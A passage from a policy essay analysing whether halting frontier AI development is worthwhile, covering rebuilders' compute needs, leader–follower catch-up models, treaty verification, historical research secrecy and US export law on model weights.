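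AI could make this shortage less important. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

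If released models could do the same for a rebuilder, the rebuilder would need fewer experts. If research had fallen to a tenth of its former pace, doubling that reduced pace would cut the small group's wait from 46 years to about 26 at the threefold rate, and from 31 to about 17 at the sixfold rate. A project with a few people and many AI agents would also be harder to find because, as Scher points out, AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

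There are good reasons not to apply METR's figure directly to a rebuilder. Anthropic has some of the world's best researchers to direct the AI, better models than anyone can download, and a great many chips. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. So a rebuilder may also lack methods for using AI well in research.

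Chips also limit how much extra labour can achieve. If a team spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did the rest of its work instantly would only double its speed. Scher notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much limited computing power slows frontier research. The problem is especially severe for the group with sixteen H100s, because a compressed K3.1 Pro would occupy about half of the cluster, leaving only the rest for experiments.

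Of the assumptions behind a halt, the scarcity of experts is probably the most likely to fail. It could fail before the halt begins if developers release the weights of models that can do most AI research unaided. Anyone rebuilding frontier AI would then need chips, time, and only a few people to supervise.

### Four rebuilders compared

The table gives the computing time four rebuilders would need, under the same assumptions as before. The numbers of chips are invented but plausible. The table leaves out time spent on experiments, recruitment and mistakes, as well as any improvement in methods.

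| Rebuilder | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |
| Chinese laboratory | 16,000 | 2 days | 6 months |
| Middle power | 2,000 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| Small private group | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

**An American laboratory** would hardly need public knowledge, because it would have its own closed models, private methods and experienced staff. The 100,000 H100-equivalents are only about half the average for the very large data centres that Liang describes. Some of the laboratory's unwritten skill would fade as engineers moved to other work, and it might have deleted or lost track of some of its training data. But if the US government left the treaty, the laboratory could probably train at the frontier again within months. While the US remained in the treaty, inspectors would be on site and would notice a run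 of this size.

**A Chinese laboratory** such as Moonshot could also rebuild without much help from published work, since it produced some of that work. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips are a third of China's computing power. If so, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 16,000 is less than 1 percent of that. More may have arrived since. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule from January, which allows case-by-case sales of H200s, could permit exports of up to a million chips.

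China has limited capacity to replace its AI chips or add more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match the frontier as it stood when a halt began, but would struggle to go far beyond it if foreign supplies stopped. As with the American laboratory, its government would be one of the treaty's two leaders, so the question is whether China would comply.

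**A middle power**, a substantial state other than the two leaders, is the case that matters most for premise 3. Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that all of Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2031, but this projection involves a lot of guesswork. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment, found that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. It reports that complete self-sufficiency is widely seen as unfeasible.

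A determined government could do better than these projects. With about $190 million, it could buy 6,000 more H100s and cut the 10^26 run from four years to one. The full 8,000 H100s would draw around 11 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling. A large factory draws a similar amount, so the power use alone would not be conspicuous. Before a halt, or if the controls on chips failed, a rich middle power could therefore plausibly match the 2026 frontier within a few years, especially if it could hire a few dozen experienced people.

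Under an enforced halt, a state trying to rebuild frontier AI would face a much harder task. It would have to buy the chips secretly from a supply chain watched by the coalition enforcing the halt, or seize them from foreign companies that would immediately complain, and then keep the project secret for years. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project. Whether the coalition would act against a friendly or nuclear-armed state is a political question.

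**A small private group** could run a compressed K3.1 Pro almost at once and fine-tune smaller models. If it could rent chips freely, it could also train a 10^24 FLOP model for a couple of million dollars. With only its own sixteen chips, it would need at least several years to train anything close to the 2026 frontier, and it would succeed only if others kept improving the methods and those improvements leaked.

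The number of capable actors falls from many thousands to a handful as the level rises and the deadline shortens. Many organisations could run a model from mid-2026, and many could find 80 H100s and train at 10^24 FLOP within a year if no one controlled the chips. Very few outside the United States and China could train at 10^26 FLOP within a year, and perhaps none could do so in secret under an enforced halt. Premise 3 is false at that level because reconstitution capacity is not universal.

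An opponent of restraint might reply that a single hostile state would be enough to defeat it. That may be true, but it is a different argument, because it depends on a particular government's chips, staff and resolve. Other governments can watch for these and try to deny them, which they could not do if everyone who had read the papers could rebuild frontier AI.

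## Whether a leading state that stops loses its advantage

Premise 4 is that restraint by leading states is worthwhile only if others cannot rebuild. If this is true, one capable rival is enough to make restraint pointless. The United States already has such a rival in China, whose companies could keep training models after an American halt.

A government could stop for several reasons, and a capable rival weakens some of them more than others. The government may expect to keep its lead long enough to stop and start again. It may want time for safety work, which means learning to control more capable systems and preparing society for them. Or it may want to get other states to stop. A rival that catches up ends the lead, but it does not undo the safety work. Getting another state to stop matters only if that state could build frontier AI.

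### How a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped

How long a lead lasts after a halt depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out for one leader and one follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the follower two sources of progress:

follower's monthly progress = *a* + *d* × *G*

Here *a* is the progress the follower makes through its own research, and *G* is the gap between its capability and the leader's. The follower also closes a share *d* of that gap each month through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from those who developed it to others.

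When the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* each month. If the gap was *G*₀ at the moment of the halt, the follower catches up after:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d*, where *u* = *d* × *G*₀ ÷ *a*.

The number *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the follower has been keeping pace six months behind and *u* is about 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 percent of its progress (3.9/4.9).

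It is convenient to measure capability in months of progress at the old pace. The gap is then 6, and the follower moves at 1 a month, with 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. The share *d* is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.133, so:

*T* = ln 4.9 ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months.

The table follows the gap through that year.

| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
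|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

At its old pace, the follower would have closed the gap in six months. It takes a year because the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so diffusion slows and it must discover most of the remaining advances itself.

The leader still loses ground quickly. To keep half of its lead, it would have to restart in under four months. If it stopped for the whole year, it would lose its entire six-month lead, but the follower would make only six months' worth of progress. If both had continued, each would have made twelve months' worth, and the leader would still be six months ahead.

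A leader could also slow down without stopping. Once the two are level, the follower has nothing left to copy and moves at speed *a*, so it cannot overtake a leader that moves at least that fast. In Gan's full model, the leader can stay ahead by spending about 0.85 percent of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, so it would have no time to react if the follower sped up.

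### The assumptions behind the twelve months

Gan's twelve-month figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group put the American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimated, without showing a calculation, that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan took a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time as given and calculated *u* from them.

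In the model, China would need a year only if diffusion from the United States supplied 94 percent of its progress with a four-month lead, or 58 percent with an eight-month lead. The model therefore can't confirm the one-year estimate.

Chinese companies seem to learn from American models by distillation, but nobody has measured how much they depend on those models. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is correct, those companies badly wanted Claude's answers, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much their own models improved.

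*America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, suggests that slowing American models alone might slow everyone. It describes its evidence as mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American ones have since adopted.

The catch-up time is sensitive to diffusion's share of the follower's progress, which is unknown. When Gan lowered that share from 81 to 41 percent and kept the six-month lag, the catch-up time fell from 12 months to 7.6. A follower whose progress had come entirely from its own research would need only six months.

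Scher and colleagues also expect the United States to gain six months by pausing alone. They seem to assume that catching up would take as long as the present lag, which is right if Chinese companies would keep their old speed with nobody ahead to copy. The companies would probably slow down somewhat, so six months looks a little low. But the year in Gan's example requires followers to depend on the leader more than anyone has demonstrated. A follower that acquired as much computing power as the leader could also close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

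Slower diffusion would help the leader only modestly, because the follower still does its own research. Halving *d* in the simple formula raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. In Gan's full model, which also lets the follower's computing power grow and lets better AI speed up its research, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

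### What stopping does to the public stock and the new flow

The model's steady rate of diffusion poorly describes how papers and weights spread. Anyone with enough disk space could download K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot published it, and a team that has absorbed a paper gains little by reading it again. It helps to separate what researchers and developers have already published (the public stock) from what they are still adding (the new flow).

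Moonshot has already used the published work and its models still trail the best American ones, so that work probably can't close much of the remaining gap. After an American halt, Moonshot could still query American closed models, hire people who know the leaders' methods, or benefit from stolen secrets. Each would help less as Moonshot approached the American level. As a rough description, it is reasonable to say that a follower like Moonshot would close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

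A government that starts from nothing after the halt would get most of its help on the first day, by downloading the best available weights, and would then depend mainly on its own research. Suppose the download leaves it six months behind the stopped leader, and its research is as fast as the follower's in the example. With no further diffusion, it would need 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months to close the gap. Most governments have far fewer chips than China, so they would probably take much longer.

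A leading state that stops no longer adds to the published research and models, but those already published remain available. Anyone can still match the models already released, but can go further this way only if someone else publishes better ones. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers could go on publishing, and a third country could go on downloading their improvements. If both countries stopped, very few developers would be left to publish better models.

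A leading state that keeps developing AI gives its followers more to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project points out that a domestic American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. It also thinks American companies are far from being able to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. In that case, the United States would lose less by halting than its measured lead suggests, because it could not have kept all of that lead by racing.

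### Using the time for safety work

In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk at every later level of capability. If both countries race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, is 80 percent. If the leader pauses capability research for twelve months and moves that computing power to safety research, the probability falls to 29 percent, even though the follower catches up completely in that time.

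These percentages are not evidence about the real danger, because Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that unrestrained development carries a 75 percent risk and that good regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent. The results also depend on what happens after one country builds AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, which is the model's final level. Gan's main case assumes that this country somehow ends the danger from the other, for instance by intervening to stop it.

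Without this assumption, the pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower still builds the same systems later and knows less about making them safe. But if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, the probability after a pause is 47 percent.

The spread of published knowledge can therefore favour restraint. Safety methods spread as easily as training methods, and nobody can recall them either. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that both countries publish their research on controlling AI, since a country that keeps the best technique to itself makes it more likely that another will lose control of a model. A rival that catches up a year later might be less dangerous if it could use an extra year of safety research. It would still have to choose to use that research,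 and it would be less likely to adopt a technique that made its models slower or more expensive.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowered the probability of catastrophe from the leader alone from 75 to 65 percent, but raised the total probability, including a racing follower, from 80 to 97 percent. Because the rule slows the leader mostly at high levels of capability, the follower has time to catch up and run equally dangerous systems. Both countries then spend longer in the most dangerous period.

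### Persuading others to stop

Barnett and Scher describe a halt in the United States as a possible step towards an international one. It would give the country time to negotiate, and the sacrifice involved would show that the government took the danger seriously. They do not expect a halt by one country to last, because other countries would eventually advance on their own.

Others argue that a leading state has more bargaining power if it keeps its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss limits on AI because of the American lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the lead, partly to gain leverage. If they are right, a leader that stops first loses bargaining power during the talks. In the worked example, it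 would lose half of its lead in four months.

China may have its own reasons to agree to a halt. The Center for American Progress argues that an uncontrollable AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably fears a rushed American model more than a Chinese one. This gives the United States something to offer, but it also weakens the case for stopping first. If American companies halted unconditionally, Beijing would no longer face the danger of a rushed American model and would have given nothing in return.

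Chinese officials might also doubt the motive for an American slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw the American debate over slowing down as a disagreement about how best to contain China. A slowdown combined with tighter controls on chips would fit that interpretation well, because a pause looks less like a concession when the leader also acts to preserve its lead.

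### Why a joint halt gives each side less time to respond

If both countries stop, the gap in capability between them stays the same. Each still has to worry that the other will secretly restart. The leader's advantage still protects it, because the follower would need time to catch up after cheating, and the leader can use that time to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

In Gan's model, this protection shrinks during the halt because computing power keeps doubling every six months, even while nobody uses it for capability research. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles research speed. A country's capacity for research therefore doubles every year, and a follower that cheats later starts with the same models but can improve them faster.

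| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the halt | 12 months |
| After 6 months | 10.25 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 18 months | 7.1 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

A response that would have been quick enough at the start can therefore come too late. If the follower cheated at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

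Gan then asks how long the two governments would find the agreement worth keeping. Inspectors discover cheating at random, at an average monthly rate *m* that depends on how much the governments spend. If cheating takes *w* months to succeed, the chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If *w* falls, the governments have to pay for a higher *m* to keep the same chance.

In the worked example, each government values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. A government caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. Neither government will spend more than 1.5 on inspections, because that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost of inspection, deterrence exceeds that limit when the catch-up time falls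 below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

That date is sensitive to the inputs:

- If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month halt remains that cheating could not succeed before it ended. If they cost twice as much, the agreement cannot start.
- If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.
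- If both countries also commit to equal safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, the agreement cannot start at the original inspection cost.

Gan assumed all of these values and says that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. When Gan used the model's own high estimates of the risk from racing, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating, because a race was so dangerous. Its threat to restart was therefore not credible, and inspections could not deter cheating. The threat became credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement was sustainable only from then until month 10.4.

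The dates are therefore not very useful as forecasts, but the reason for the shrinking window is sound. If chips keep accumulating, an agreement becomes easier to break even while everyone obeys it. An agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would remove this cause, although secret improvements in algorithms could still shrink the window. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow chip production to continue. They acknowledge the concern that if countries keep any chips, a breach may happen too quickly to stop. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

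### The argument that someone else will build it

American officials often defend continued development by pointing to China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. Qi reports that a week later House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that if America paused to focus on safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

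Bessent's remark assumes that China will refuse to cooperate, as the Center for American Progress observes. It is an objection to one country stopping alone, which few people recommend except as a temporary step. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

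Whether someone else would build the technology, and how soon, depends on who has stopped.

| Who stops | Who might come next | Time gained | Who gives the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Chinese companies | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
| The United States alone | Chinese companies | About a year | AI Futures Project |
| The United States and China, without global enforcement | The next closest country or company | Perhaps a couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
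| The United States and China, under an agreement that holds | A secret project or a state outside the agreement | Years, potentially decades | AI Futures Project |

These are all informal judgements. The estimate of a couple of years seems to be based on how far other countries' models trail today. Those countries improve with the help of new American and Chinese releases, which would end if both countries halted. The true figure could therefore be considerably longer, or it could be shorter if one of the trailing countries began a much larger programme than any it has now.

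Surpassing a stopped leader is also slower than catching up with it, because the follower has nobody left to copy. In the example, China reaches the American stopping point after twelve months. At its own rate of 0.2 months of progress a month, it would then need another 30 months to make the next six months' worth. More chips and better AI assistance would shorten this, but the claim that "someone else will" build it is still much stronger for superintelligence than for the models of 2026. Scher and colleagues note that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence.

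It is also unclear how hard China would try. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government, not to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. But those priorities formed while China was behind. The government might change them if its companies took the lead, and the companies may have more ambitious goals.

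China could catch up faster, and could even take the lead, if it pooled its chips in one project and the United States did not. In an earlier comparison of the two countries, the AI Futures Project pointed out that both divide their chips among many companies, and that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced computing power.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers this objection but still thinks the United States can slow down without losing its advantage. In Parrack's view, the country's real advantage over China is having nine times as much computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and experiments, so the country with more of it can move faster. Anthropic, which wants democracies to stay ahead, also attributes much of their lead to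 computing power.

A leader that keeps its chips may be able to regain a lost lead. In one run of Gan's model, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month halt while the leader waits. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. This result would not hold if the follower had as many chips as the leader or could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

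### States outside an agreement

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement that China and the members of NATO have signed but some weaker states have not. In this scenario, one of the non-signatories, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre.

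Finke recommends letting signatories withdraw after four months' notice in such a case. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. This assumes that they cannot reliably prevent or predict the outsider's build-up. The enforcement measures in Scher and colleagues' draft are meant to prevent it, starting with controls on chip exports to states outside the agreement.

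Restraint therefore remains worthwhile even if an outsider starts to rebuild. The signatories still have their chips, engineers and closed models, which are better than the models the outsider can download. They would lose their advantage if they failed to notice the project, or noticed it but couldn't agree to act.

Four months' notice would be too slow against a close rival, though. If a leader in Gan's model had to wait four months before restarting, the agreement would hold only while the follower needed at least 6.9 + 4 = 10.9 months to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in about month four of the halt. Negotiators would need a faster procedure for a secret breach than for an ordinary withdrawal.

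Restarting is also risky. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power built up during a long agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended. One small state's project could then set off a race among much larger powers with more chips than before. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. A weak outsider could do more harm by provoking leaders to abandon the agreement than through anything it built.

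### When restraint fails and when it pays

Restraint fails most clearly if a brief lead can secure a permanent advantage. Suppose a country that had the best AI for only a few months could disable its rivals' weapons or stop them from building their own AI. Suppose also that the United States, with a six-month lead, halts alone. China pools its chips and stops publishing, so American officials can't tell how close it is. The officials take months to agree to restart, and the safety research they hoped for has produced little. By then, China has caught up or already won.

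If the United States stopped and China continued, the United States would have done better to continue. This takes only one capable rival, whether or not anyone else can rebuild the technology. But it is no reason to think that both countries should continue.

The case for restraint is strongest if the main danger comes from the AI itself. If nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than today's, the first country to build one may also be the first harmed by it. A six-month lead would then offer little protection, and racing would bring both countries to the danger sooner. Delay would benefit the leader even if a rival reached the same point a year later, provided that someone used the year to make such systems safer.

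Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule. A leading state can gain from restraint even when others can rebuild, if the delay is worth more to it than the lead it gives up. For a government that stops alone, the delay is probably between six months and a year, and stopping makes sense only if the government fears losing control of AI more than it fears being overtaken. If China stops too, the United States gives up much less of its lead and probably gains several years of delay, but it has to detect cheating quickly enough to respond.

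## Withholding future research and weights

No one can take back the papers and weights already public, but researchers and developers still decide whether to publish new ones. Withholding new work would do little to slow a close rival. In Gan's simple formula, halving the rate of diffusion delays the follower by about four months. Withholding could do more to slow a government that starts from nothing after a halt and depends on other people's publications.

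### Earlier attempts to withhold research

In January 1939, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, the process might power a bomb. He asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and on 22 April it reported in *Nature* that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive.

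Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit, which asked authors to delay anything of military value. At Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi also withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered, but Fermi's measurement could have corrected it.

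The lack of new fission papers also led one Soviet physicist to suspect a secret bomb project. In 1942, Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists no longer published on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

The physicists protected valuable details even though the basic discovery was already public. AI is in a similar position, since the transformer is public but the leading companies keep many recent training methods secret. However, nuclear physics was a small field, and many of its leading researchers had fled fascism in Europe and needed little persuading to withhold their results.

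After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* tested this "born secret" rule with an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had worked out from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March, but in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

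The ban on Morland's article lasted six months and failed because more than one outsider could work out the secret. Even so, very few countries have built hydrogen bombs since. Anyone who wants one still needs nuclear material, specialised factories and a working atomic bomb to set it off. Similarly, someone who reads a paper on a training method still needs chips to train a model, whereas published weights are a model that has already been trained.

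In the early 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1994, the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, later printed its code in books, took the books to Europe and scanned the code back into computers.

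Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech and that officials had too much freedom to refuse export licences. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. By then, programmers abroad were also offering strong encryption, and American companies were complaining about lost sales.

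An attempt to withhold research on bird flu failed because no one found a workable way to send the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full within three months. When the board first saw the papers, the experiments were finished and the journals' reviewers had copies, so it had fewer options than it would have had before the experiments began.

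### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI brought this debate to AI in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It then released larger versions in stages over nine months. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces this approach to computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the manufacturer before they tell the public.

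In August, before OpenAI had released the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of it. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Training their version took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Withholding weights is therefore weak protection if the method is public and training is cheap. Training has since become much more expensive. Renting chips for a single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million, far more than two students could afford.

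The leading American companies already withhold the weights of their best models. But other companies, many of them Chinese, have enough chips to train models that are nearly as good, and they keep publishing the weights.

### Whom publication helps

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, expected openness to do mostly good in the short term because more people could use the technology. In the longer term, he worried that sharing code and scientific results would narrow the gap between competing developers. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a year making its system safe and still finish first, but not if openness has cut that lead to a month.

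But Bostrom also thought that openness makes one company or government less likely to monopolize advanced AI. He was more confident about the benefits of openness about safety techniques and developers' goals.

Bostrom's concern about narrow leads applies differently under a halt. Signatories are no longer racing, but each still relies on having enough time to respond if another cheats. New publications shorten that time because a cheating signatory can use them as easily as anyone else.

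Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether attackers can use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". It also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place.

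For software flaws, these considerations usually favour publication. A manufacturer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. In nuclear engineering they favour withholding, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. AI misuse often exploits social habits that no one can change with a software update. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices.

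Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress. By their test, a new training method published during a halt would mostly favour rebuilders, who could use it to train a better model. It would give inspectors little help in finding the rebuilders' chips.

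A publication most helps people who can use it but could not have discovered its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Original ideas help experts who could almost have come up with them, code helps less skilled teams, and weights help people who cannot afford the training. A middle power with 2,000 chips could probably benefit from all three. A large American or Chinese laboratory could discover many methods itself. A group with sixteen chips could run or adapt some new weights but would gain little from a method that works only at large scale.

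Researchers often defend publishing by arguing that someone else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good way to choose a common rule, but if only one laboratory follows it, others will still publish.

### Published material in American law

US export controls do not apply to most material that is already public. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on a public website is enough to qualify, as is sending a manuscript to a journal with the intention that the work become public. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists related exemptions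 for the results of fundamental research and for published patents, unless the government has imposed a secrecy order.

As a result, a company may need a licence to send a controlled file to one customer in Beijing but not to post the same file publicly.

The regulation makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception covers ready-to-use files but not descriptions, and weights are much closer to ready-to-use files than research papers are. The government could try to add an exception for weights, but it would be useful only for models that developers had not yet published.

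In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models but left published weights alone. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each better open release would therefore exempt more closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, objects that the rule left most open AI development outside the controls.

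The Trump administration has chosen not to enforce that rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The directive that led Anthropic to shut down two closed models in June 2026 treated remote access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown calls this treatment novel, and one of Anthropic's customers has challenged the directive in court.

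The First Amendment's protection of speech may limit the government's power to restrict publication. Research papers are plainly speech, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that require official approval before publication. It is less certain that weights count as speech. In Bernstein's encryption case, the judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn from one another, and they warned that much software is not expressive. People do not read a model's weights, such as K3's 2.8 trillion numbers, for that purpose.

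Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what AI models write is protected speech. Someone challenging a ban on weights might use this argument, though it concerns a model's output, not the weights themselves. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Based on the withdrawn 1999 ruling, those protections might be clear criteria, a deadline for each decision, and prompt review by a court.

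### The policy dispute of 2026

The American dispute over open weights intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot announced K3. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that White House science official Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, arguing that distillation is common in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes this as the first direct Chinese government response.

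*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry's letter of 24 July 2026 against broad restrictions, argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying to train one, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It concedes that modified versions of released weights are "difficult to trace or reverse".

*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organised the letter. OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, once their absence had become news, and Anthropic had not signed by 29 July. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software, and would gain if more people ran their own models. Their financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it does not make their arguments wrong.

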